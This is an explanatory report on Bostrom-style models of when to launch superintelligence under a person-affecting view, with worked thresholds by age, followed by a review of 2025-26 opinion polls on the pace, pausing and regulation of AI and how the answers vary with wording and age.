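# Public opinion on the pace of AI and the self-interested case for speed

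## Why models that count only living people often favour speed

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, including medical research. Several companies are trying to build it, and people disagree sharply about how fast they should go. Some writers want a long pause or an outright ban because they expect a badly made superintelligence to kill everyone. Others answer that delay would also lead to deaths, because people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence that worked as intended could find treatments for much of what kills them.

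Timing models quantify this disagreement. The modeller estimates how dangerous a launch would be today, how quickly safety research is reducing the danger, and how long people might live if the launch went well. The modeller then calculates which launch date gives the best expected outcome. That date depends heavily on whose outcomes are counted. If only people alive today count, the best date is often soon, and it is soonest for the old and the sick. Yet pollsters find that most respondents, including older ones, want AI developed more slowly. Whether the polls and the models conflict depends on what the models assume.

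### Whose lives count

The person-affecting view, as used here, is that a choice should be judged by its effects on people who already exist. The impersonal view also includes people whose existence depends on the choice. Suppose everyone on Earth died painlessly tonight. Under the person-affecting view, the loss would be enormous but limited to the remaining lives of about eight billion people, around forty years each on average. Under the impersonal view, that would be a small part of the loss, because no later generations would exist.

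Philosophers have argued for decades over which of these views to accept. *The Nonidentity Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from Derek Parfit's phrase for the person-affecting idea, "what is bad must be bad for someone". Jan Narveson made the point half-jokingly, saying that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. People who accept this idea may still have to do a great deal for strangers, provided that the strangers exist, so the idea is not selfish.

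The main difficulty for the person-affecting view shows up in a case of Parfit's. A community decides to use up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. But the decision also changes who has children with whom, and when, so the people who live badly in the third century would never have been born under a policy of conservation. If their lives are still worth living, the decision was worse for none of them, and the person-affecting view has trouble explaining what was wrong with it. Impersonal theories avoid this problem. The standard example, total utilitarianism, adds up well-being regardless of who enjoys it. But it implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and some give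 weight to both kinds of value. A result that follows only from the person-affecting view is therefore worth knowing, but it cannot settle what to do.

In a short paper, *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) applied the contrast to the speed of technology. He argued that on the impersonal view, which counts all possible people, safety matters far more than speed. Even on his most conservative estimate, each second of delay in settling the surrounding supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses a minute fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. Someone who takes the impersonal view should therefore accept a delay of more than ten million years if it lowers the risk of such a permanent disaster by one percentage point.

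Someone who counts only existing people cannot reason like this, because a perfectly safe launch in ten million years, or even in a hundred and fifty, saves nobody who is alive now. Bostrom wrote that such a person would have to balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. He did not calculate the best balance.

### Launch or never

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), a working paper, presents a series of models that take a person-affecting view, counting only effects on people now alive. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient may live for some months, with a daily risk of death that slowly grows. The operation could kill the patient, but if it succeeds it brings many years of better health. Whether and when to operate depends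 on how long the patient would last untreated and on whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which several writers have used, because a person can stay safe by declining to play roulette, while humanity has no safe option. About 170,000 people already die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades.

The metaphor conveys the structure of the argument well but leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses to risk only their own life, while a launch risks everyone's, including the lives of people who would have refused. A central complaint in the mathematician Olle Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom never discusses consent. Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step.

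Person-affecting calculations also make no distinction between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of one person in ten, because the expected loss of years of life is the same. Bostrom notes that his catastrophe probability could equally stand for the expected fraction of the population that a launch would kill. On the impersonal view the two cases are very different, because only the first could end the human species.

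The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would no longer age, but they would still have accidents. At a constant death rate, average remaining life is one divided by the rate, and 1 ÷ 0.0007 is about 1,400 years.

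Now let x be the catastrophe probability, the chance that the launch kills everyone. A launch gives each person a chance of 1 − x of getting 1,400 years and a chance of x of getting nothing. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is the same as

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

So a person who cares only about expected years of life, and who must choose between launching now and never launching, should accept a launch that is 96% likely to kill them.

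This number reflects the ratio of 40 to 1,400 and has little to do with AI. Any gamble with the same prize would have the same limit. A smaller prize lowers the limit a great deal. If ageing proves hard to treat and superintelligence adds only 20 years, people can expect 60 more years instead of 40, and the limit becomes 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. That is still a high risk by the standards of any other technology, but many people who worry about AI think the danger is greater.

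Bostrom allows for the possibility that life after launch would be better as well as longer. If a year of life after launch is worth twice as much as a year now, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6% with the long prize and from 33% to 67% with the short one. The general formula for the limit is 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the corresponding quality weights.

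However, hardly anyone who would accept a 96% risk of death rather than never launch would accept that risk today if it might fall to 50% in a few years. The launch-or-never test shows that a permanent ban would leave living people worse off, but not that they should hurry.

### When to launch

For that, the model must include time. As before, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ is the rate after a successful one. The probability of catastrophe at a given moment is p. In the model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, called the safety progress rate. If this rate is 10%, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. The calculation uses the continuous version of the rate, k, which for 10% a year is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

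Consider putting off the launch for one more short interval, and measure everything per year of waiting. The person may die in the meantime, at rate m₀, and so miss a launch that would have been worth (1 − p)/m₁ years on average. Against this, safety work lowers the catastrophe probability at rate kp, and each unit of risk removed is worth 1/m₁ years. The person also lives through the wait itself, which adds a year per year. Waiting pays as long as

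1 + kp/m₁ > m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

Multiply through by m₁, collect the terms in p, and the condition becomes p(m₀ + k) > m₀ − m₁. The best moment to launch is therefore the moment when the catastrophe probability has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

If the risk starts at p₀, it takes (1/k) × ln(p₀/p*) years to fall to p*. If p₀ is already below p*, the best wait is zero.

Because m₁ is so small, the threshold is close to m₀/(m₀ + k). It rises with the current death rate and falls with the rate of safety progress. Faster safety progress therefore lowers the risk a person should accept, but it also brings the risk down sooner, so it can either lengthen or shorten the best wait. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted to an online forum tabulates the results for someone with 40 years left. From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is zero if safety improves by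 1% a year, 9.4 years at 10%, 3.9 years at 50% and 1.7 years at 90%. The wait is short at both extremes because waiting gains little when progress is very slow, and the risk soon becomes acceptable when progress is very fast.

The recommended wait also depends on the starting risk. With 10% yearly progress, a launch that is 5% likely to end in catastrophe should go ahead at once, and one at 20% should wait about eight months. Long delays appear in the table when the starting risk is very high and progress is very slow or absent. At a starting risk of 99%, the wait is 58 years if progress is 0.1% a year, and the table gives "never" if there is no progress. Over most of the range, the wait is under ten years. The models favour speed in this sense, but they still allow delays that would seem long to a company in a race.

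Bostrom's model gives short waits because it counts the deaths of individual people as the harm of delay. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom lists among his forerunners, also weighs the background danger of waiting against the one-off danger of launching, but it maximises the chance that humanity survives. Its death rate is therefore the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out the species, which is far smaller than the yearly chance that a given person dies. With an illustrative rate of 0.1% a year, the same 10% safety progress and no further danger after a successful launch, the threshold is just under 1%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% is about 38 years. With the 2.5% yearly death rate of a person who has 40 years left, the same formula gives a threshold of 19% and a wait of nine years.

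It follows that an actor that cares mainly about its own survival should take bigger risks than would be best for humanity. For instance, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war would, by this reasoning, launch its AI once the probability of an AI catastrophe had fallen to almost 9%. Other countries would share that danger without having faced the same threat of nuclear war.

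### The same launch at three ages

Bostrom's 40 years is an average over the world's population, and most people's remaining life expectancy is higher or lower. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives a remaining life expectancy of 59.7 years for Americans aged 20, 41.0 for those aged 40 and 9.4 for those aged 80. Rounded to 60, 40 and 9, these figures can be used to test how much age matters.

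For the 40-year-old, with a 50% catastrophe probability and 10% yearly safety progress, the death rate is 1/40 (0.025) before launch, written m₀, and 1/1,400 (0.0007) after. The threshold is (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105), or about 0.19, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall from 50% to that level. For the other two ages, only m₀ changes.

| Age | Years left without superintelligence | Yearly death rate | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
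|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 1.7% | 13% | about 13 years |
| 40 | 40 | 2.5% | 19% | about 9 years |
| 80 | 9 | 11.1% | 51% | none |

The result for 40 years comes from Bostrom's table. The rows for 60 and 9 years were calculated for this report using his formula.

The differences are large in expected years of life. An immediate launch gives each of the three 700 expected years, half of 1,400. Waiting nine years, which is best for the 40-year-old, cuts the 80-year-old's expectation to about 410 years, because that person will probably die before the launch. The 20-year-old, however, would lose nearly 300 expected years if the launch happened today instead of in thirteen years, so no date is best for both of them.

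The constant death rate in this example is a strong simplification. It implies that a 20-year-old has a 15% chance of dying within ten years, while the chance in the life tables of Arias and colleagues is below 1%. For an 80-year-old, it implies a 67% chance, compared with 56% in the tables. Real death rates start low and rise with age, so assuming a constant rate makes waiting look more dangerous than it is, especially for the young.

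A rough correction is to replace the flat death rate in the formula with the rate at a person's current age, calculated from the survivor counts in the tables. The best waits are then about 28 years for the 20-year-old, 19 for the 40-year-old and 3 for the 80-year-old. Younger people still have longer best waits, and the gap between young and old is wider. But every wait is longer, and launching today is no longer best even for the 80-year-old. Quoting Bostrom's single-digit delays as the self-interested optimum for a person in mid-life can therefore mislead, because much of their shortness comes from the flat death rate.

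### What Bostrom does and does not claim

In a note at the head of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns readers against fixating on the specific numbers. He says he had planned a companion analysis from an impersonal perspective but left it for future work that "might never get done". Which timeline is best all things considered would also depend on other important factors. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, including theology, the possibility that we live in a simulation and the moral status of digital minds, though he regards them as relevant.

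The models in Bostrom's paper assume that someone can choose the launch date, but he points out that nobody controls it. An attempt to change the date might push development into secret programmes or less careful countries, or might become a permanent ban. For such reasons, he writes, the analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy. Later versions of the model, which give less weight to distant years and account for risk aversion, lead him to a rule of thumb that includes a brief pause just before deployment.

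Häggström finds these qualifications inadequate. He calls the restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause, which would let Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion by saying it was only the output of a calculation, and he argues that writers are responsible for choosing which analyses to publish and which to postpone. His objection has some merit. Some sentences in the paper, such as the one about surgery and roulette, omit the condition "if you hold the person-affecting view", and a hurried policymaker could easily read them as advice. But the objection concerns framing and priorities, and does not affect the derivation.

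### Who should be in a hurry

Bostrom infers from the models that, other things equal, self-interest should lead people who are old, sick, poor or miserable to prefer earlier launch dates than people who are comfortable and secure.

The reasoning in the table applies to both the old and the sick, though illness can make the case for speed more extreme than age does. In the model, a patient with two years to live has a death rate of about 50% a year, and at 10% safety progress the patient's threshold is above 80%. Such a patient loses little if the launch fails and has almost no chance of living to see a later one.

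Bostrom thinks poor and miserable people have less to lose and more to gain, because their quality of life is low. In the basic timing model, however, this hardly affects the best launch date. Even if life after launch were infinitely better than life now, the 40-year-old's best wait would shorten only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because 1,400 years of life at today's quality already outweigh almost everything else in the calculation. Quality makes a real difference only when distant years count for less than near ones. With a 3% yearly discount, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best wait in the same case of 11.3 years if life after launch is no better than life now, and 6.7 years if it is twice as good.

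Poor people also have a reason to favour speed, because they can expect to die sooner on average. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. He adds that poor countries' younger populations narrow the gap in average remaining years but do not close it. This supports the prediction that the poor will favour speed, but the prediction is weaker than the one for the old and needs more assumptions.

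This argument assumes that old people would value extra centuries as much as anyone else. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, by contrast, a life of about seventy years is complete, and further years add little. If that were right, a successful launch would offer the old much less, while a failed one could still deprive the young of a normal lifespan, so the best launch date for society would be later. Bostrom rejects the view. He suspects that people confuse old age with the pain, illness and loneliness that now come with it, which a successful launch is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients valued the time they had left, but the study asked only about months and doesn't show that they would want to live another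 thousand years.

The prediction concerns prudential interest, which is what is best for a person's own future, whether or not the person knows it or says so. It does not forecast stated preferences, the answers that people give to pollsters. Bostrom makes this distinction in a footnote to the prediction, where he lists reasons why what people say may differ from what serves them. Groups may hold different beliefs about how risky superintelligence is or how good life after it would be. They may also differ about matters the models exclude, such as religion. People care about others, so an old person with a beloved grandchild may want a slower timeline than self-interest alone would suggest. Some people care about future generations who do not exist yet. A few may have private reasons for haste, such as profit or glory. People can also misunderstand their own interests, or adjust what they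 say to fit what seems socially acceptable.

These reasons have different consequences for the models. An 80-year-old who thinks that the medicine will never reach people like her disagrees with an input, and a model that used her estimate may well show no benefit from hurrying. A man who would give up his own chance of a longer life to make his grandchildren safer may accept every number in the model and still want something that it does not measure. The prediction could be right about what is good for people while the poll points the other way only if they misjudge their interests or hide their real wishes from the interviewer. A respondent who says that AI is moving too fast may have one or more of these reasons, and the answer alone does not reveal which.

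## What polls in the United States, Britain and elsewhere find about the pace of AI

In a September 2026 poll, 64% of American adults said that AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said it was developing too slowly, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Another 27% answered "about right", according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults for the poll between 24 and 28 September.

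This is a pace question, in which respondents pick a speed without being told the downsides of going slower or faster. Other organisations asked much the same thing earlier in the year. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, surveyed 5,119 adults in February. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in June. YouGov (2026) asked its question at the turn of May and June, in a regular poll for *The Economist*.

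| Source | Fielded in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, for Pew | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, for *The Economist* | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Registered voters gave Fox News similar answers last winter. In *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, Fox News reports that 6 in 10 say the use of AI is moving too quickly, 3 in 10 that the pace is right and 6% that it is too slow. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) discussed that poll on 3 February. The highest figure of the year comes from an earlier YouGov poll, on 9–11 May, where 71% answered "too fast" to a similar question. Three weeks later the figure was 65%. Opinion probably did not shift that much in three weeks, since a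 small change of wording and ordinary sampling error can easily produce a six-point gap.

The three figures in the table agree less closely when people who gave no opinion are excluded. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among the rest, 75% said "too fast", and the YouGov figure on the same basis is 74%. In the AP-NORC poll, where almost everybody gave an opinion, the figure is only 65%. People without a firm opinion probably choose "about right" when they can't easily say that they don't know. If so, people who worry about the pace have firmer opinions than people who are content with it.

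Between February and September, the leaders of some AI companies began calling for a slowdown, as Ortutay and Sanders note, and President Trump argued against one because of competition with China. The share saying "too fast" was nearly the same in Pew's poll at the start of this period and AP-NORC's at the end. Because the polls came from different pollsters and used different wording, this comparison could miss a modest change, but a large one is unlikely.

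Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say AI is moving too quickly, though majorities of both parties say so. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly". YouGov found a much smaller gap in the spring, 71% to 66%. AP-NORC asked about AI in the United States while a Republican president was publicly resisting a slowdown, and some Republicans may have taken the question to be about him. The age breakdowns, covered in the next section, are less consistent.

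People who give this answer often have something ordinary in mind. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would run on his interstate day and night and take his job. A science teacher in Utah worried about children and privacy. When YouGov asked respondents to compare AI's thinking and reasoning with a human's, 43% called it worse, 21% about the same and 17% better, so they generally did not think of AI as close to superintelligence. The word "AI" in a question about pace therefore covers chatbots, self-driving trucks, deepfakes and data centres, while the timing models are about one future system that could kill everyone or greatly extend their lives. A respondent can have a firm view on the pace of AI without having considered such a system.

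Thinking AI is moving fast is also different from wanting it to slow down. The Quinnipiac University Poll, an academic polling institute in Connecticut, asked Americans in March how AI's pace compared with their expectations, and a slight majority said it was faster (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That answer expresses surprise, while "too fast" adds a judgement but doesn't show what the respondent would give up to change the pace.

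### Making respondents choose

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, asked Americans whether the government should put AI safety rules or speed first. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. Only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules, and 11% were unsure. But 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Evidently most respondents wanted both and chose the rules when they had to pick.

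*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% would not.

These majorities are weak evidence that people would make a sacrifice for safety, because most respondents already think AI is moving too fast and see slower development as a benefit in itself. In October 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, without mentioning delay. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 76% said yes and 12% said no. Gallup and Quinnipiac mentioned delay in their questions and found no less support. The questions differ in other ways too, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the idea that few people see delay as a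 loss.

Other pollsters included a reason for going faster in their questions. The 2025 Axios Harris poll asked whether companies should take their time over AI and avoid errors, even if breakthroughs came later, or hurry to reach breakthroughs sooner and accept some mistakes. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% chose the slower option and 23% the faster one. Fox News mentioned national rivalry when it polled 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach that manages potential risks, and 2 in 10 favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Researchers at Rutgers University asked about regulation in August 2026. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% favoured strict regulation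 because of AI's potential risks, and 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation.

Among people who gave a preference, the option of speed or light regulation gets about 10% in the Gallup question and 9% in Quinnipiac's, neither of which gives a reason for speed. It gets 20% when the reason is China, 23% when it is breakthroughs and 30% when it is innovation, so it remains far behind in all five polls. Five polls by five organisations can't prove that the reasons caused the difference, and the Rutgers question is about regulation and never mentions speed. Still, the order is what one would expect if some people will accept faster AI once they hear a reason for it.

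The Fox results also show that wanting caution is different from wanting AI to slow down. Less than two months after 8 in 10 voters chose the careful approach, 6 in 10 told the same pollster that AI was moving too quickly. Roughly a fifth of voters, then, want care but don't think the present pace is too fast. "Careful" is an attractive word, and people who think current practice is careful enough can still choose it. Fox's later question about priorities also included an option with attractive wording. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that most voters put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, but probably very few voters would say they oppose the public interest.

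### From 21% to 82% for stopping

Support for stopping AI development varies greatly with the other options a poll offers. In September, Quinnipiac gave respondents four statements about what American AI companies should do and asked which came closest to their view. Stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated drew 30%, and slowing down drew 47%. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two statements or gave no answer. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on a poll published twelve days earlier, similarly says that a majority of Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

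The clearest example of a wording effect comes from the AI Policy Institute, a polling organisation that calls its research independent but also campaigns for AI regulation. On 10 and 11 June 2026 it asked 1,007 likely voters about policies including a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves them safe. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that when the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

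| Policy | What respondents could choose instead | Support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute |
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, or one of two other options | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
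| Build no AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | Disagreeing | 82% | AI Policy Institute |

The same survey supports both the claim that 63% of voters want a ban on more powerful AI and the claim that only 21% do. Each figure measures a preference between two options. The 63% mostly reflects dislike of having no rules at all, which is also how the institute interprets it. The 82% figure is the most relevant to superintelligence, because it is the only one in the table about AI smarter than humans, but it needs caution because respondents only had to agree or disagree with a statement. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and this one didn't mention anything they might give up, such as getting a new medicine sooner.

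The Future of Life Institute, which organised a well-known open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, also got a high figure when it surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. In Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds support an immediate pause on developing advanced AI until someone has proved it safe, and nearly three-quarters support slow and heavily regulated development. Many people must therefore support both, and the poll doesn't show which they prefer. Quinnipiac's question had respondents choose between four options, and slowing down was the most common answer.

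Polls sponsored by groups with an interest in the answer deserve some suspicion, because the sponsors choose the questions and which results to headline. The AI Policy Institute also drew its respondents from online panels that people join voluntarily, often for small payments. AP-NORC and Pew recruit at random, so their samples are more likely to represent the country. But Fox News, and Gallup working with a partner devoted to American competitiveness, also found large majorities for caution, and neither had an obvious reason to look for it. On the pace questions, between 1% and 8% of respondents want AI to move faster. That is the most robust result in these polls, because the share has stayed small under every pollster's wording, while support for an outright stop is the least robust.

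### Britain and other countries

Two British surveys asked about AI regulation, which is related to pace but distinct from it. In January 2025 YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding limits on the most powerful systems. *Time* magazine reported the following month that 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 72% of the British public would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62% about two years earlier.

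The 60% figure is interesting because it measures support for a proposal to "outlaw" something close to superintelligence. But the American results give reason for caution. A ban that wins 60% by itself could win far less when offered alongside a strict licensing system, and the sponsor wanted support for strong measures. The second survey has no such sponsor, and it has the milder finding that people would feel more comfortable with AI if it were regulated, which does not imply that they favor any particular pace.

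To compare countries, Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to half by June 2025, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). When Pew Research Center (2026) repeated the question with 3,488 adults in late June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both.

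Faverio and Kikuchi add that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked in 2025. The median across all 25 countries was 34%, and the figure in South Korea was 16%. Low concern does not necessarily mean enthusiasm, since a person can be equally concerned and excited. In 2024 Ipsos, a French polling company, asked more directly about enthusiasm in 32 countries. The share who said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks was 83% in China, 80% in Indonesia, 77% in Thailand and 39% in the United States. Ipsos cautions that its online samples in countries such as China, Indonesia and Thailand are more urban, better educated and richer than the population, so the true gap with the United States is probably somewhat smaller.

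Neither company asked in these surveys whether AI should develop faster. A Thai respondent who likes AI products may still want their makers to take more time over the next versions, as many Americans who like AI do. Still, the American figures don't represent the world's public, since most people alive today live in Asia. If a timing model is supposed to serve everyone now living, the views of a few thousand Americans are a small part of the evidence about what people want, although they are the best documented part.

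### What people do

Americans are using AI more, even though many want it to slow down. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024, when Pew asked a slightly different question. About a quarter used them every day, and 20% had used one for medical advice. Of all adults, 30% said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. In the headline of its March poll, Quinnipiac reported that AI use was increasing while views of AI were souring.

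People can use AI and still want its development to slow down, so their use of it is not a good reason to discount what they tell pollsters. Someone who stops using ChatGPT loses its help with letters and spreadsheets but makes no noticeable difference to how fast OpenAI builds the next model. Similarly, a driver may keep up with the traffic and still vote for a lower speed limit. The Rutgers survey found that about half of Americans describe themselves as worried about AI, including people who use it daily.

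Heavy use of AI suggests that people don't reject it altogether. In the AP-NORC survey, about half of adults also said promoting technological innovation should be a very or extremely important goal for the government. About 8 in 10 said the same about keeping AI under human control, and nearly as many about protecting workers.

Opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers where AI companies train and run their models, comes closer to a choice about pace, because a community that rejects a data centre decides for everyone in it. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres featured prominently in major political races before the 2026 midterm elections.

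In the YouGov poll, 60% opposed building a data centre in their community and 24% supported it. Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults found 65% opposed, and Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 72% of those opponents cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. People raise the same objections to factories and warehouses. A town that rejects a data centre over its water supply slows AI a little if the company does not build elsewhere, but the decision does not show what residents think about superintelligence.

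One result from the AI Policy Institute suggests that some voters may oppose data centres for reasons besides bills and water. Offered a choice between local data centres with no rules specific to AI and no data centres at all, 57% of voters chose none. When the institute changed the alternative to data centres whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%. The guardrails covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers, such as retraining. None of them would lower an electricity bill or save any water. Perhaps a fifth of voters oppose a data centre partly because of the AI systems it runs, or perhaps they just prefer whichever option sounds like a compromise, as respondents often do. A poll that offered cheaper electricity as the concession would help to distinguish between these explanations.

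### Longer life in exchange for risk

None of the polls described here asked people whether they would accept some risk of catastrophe for a chance of a much longer life, which is the central question in the timing models. Respondents could choose speed for the sake of breakthroughs, innovation or an advantage over China, but nobody told them that a breakthrough might be a treatment for ageing, or that they might die before a delay ended.

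A few poll questions come close to testing whether people would accept more risk to get AI's benefits sooner. In a 2026 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 35.6% agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI. That statement treats not building AI as a possible wrong, which is how Bostrom sees delay, but "potential benefits" is vague and the statement doesn't mention any danger in creating AI. When YouGov presented a remark adapted from an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, without naming him, 61% agreed that AI can be embraced to alleviate suffering so long as people keep their capacity for relationship and love. A CBS News poll found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but also wanted to slow it down. These answers make it unlikely that the public simply overlooks the medical or scientific benefits, but they don't show how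 much risk people would accept to have them sooner.

A poll that matched the models would need to give both the risk and the length of the delay. It might take Bostrom's example of a person with 40 years left and offer a choice between a launch today with a 50% chance of killing everyone and a launch in about nine years with a 19% chance, with a reminder that some respondents would die during the wait. Many people would find this bizarre, and answers about such large and unfamiliar risks would probably shift with small changes in presentation, as answers about bans do. The existing trade-off questions are only weak evidence of how people would answer. Support for speed was roughly ten to twenty points higher when pollsters named a benefit, but the benefit went to the country or to nobody in particular. An extra thousand years of life would be a personal benefit, and respondents who believed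 in it might answer quite differently from those who took it for science fiction.

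## Whether older, sicker and poorer people want faster AI

Bostrom's models imply that, other things equal, support for faster AI should rise with age, illness and poverty. A poll showing that most older people want caution doesn't necessarily show that they want more caution than younger people do.

The Fox News poll of December 2025 asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of China. Balara reports that majorities of every group chose the careful approach, but that voters aged 65 and over were more supportive of speed than voters under 30. That age difference is in the direction the models predict.

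How preferences change with age is a better test of the models than whether most old people favor caution. How long an old person should want to wait depends on inputs that nobody knows, such as how dangerous a launch would be today, so many versions of the models are compatible with a cautious majority among the old. But if everyone uses the same inputs, the models never give an old person a longer wait than a young one.

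### Conflicting age gradients

The Axios Harris poll, which offered a choice between slower AI and faster breakthroughs, found one of the largest age gaps, and it runs against the prediction that older people want faster AI. Axios reports that 91% of baby boomers, who were then in their sixties and seventies, preferred companies to go slowly, compared with 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z, the youngest adults. Harris interviewed 2,123 adults in May 2025, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). Caution did not rise steadily with age, since Generation Z was 11 points more cautious than millennials, but boomers were the most cautious group by 14 points.

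Polls about the pace of AI give mixed results. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports that 79% of people aged 65 and over and 64% of people under 30 answered "too fast" in the poll of 9–11 May 2026. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) describes a later poll in that series, in which 28% of adults under 45 and 18% of those 45 and over thought the pace was about right. In January, Fox News (2026) also found that voters over 65 were more likely than voters under 30 to say AI was moving too fast.

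AP-NORC found the reverse in September, with people under 30 expressing more concern than people aged 60 or older, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The article, a reprint of the Associated Press story, does not give the size of the gap. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports almost no difference by age in Pew's February survey, where between 61% and 65% of every age group said "too quickly". That survey is the largest of these, and its result is the least likely to be due to chance.

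Two sets of tables give exact figures on related questions. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) breaks down the institute's June poll of likely voters. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covers two of the center's surveys, which included a question on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI.

| Source | Answer | Youngest group | Oldest group |
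|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Companies should go slowly | 74% (Generation Z) | 91% (boomers) |
| YouGov | AI is moving too fast | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65+) |
| AI Policy Institute | No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | 76% (18–34) | 91% (65+) |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban more powerful AI, rather than have no regulation | 64% (18–34) | 74% (65+) |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban more powerful AI, rather than set safety standards | 24% (18–34) | 21% (65+) |
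| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Too little regulation (June–July 2026) | 74% (18–29) | 70% (65+) |

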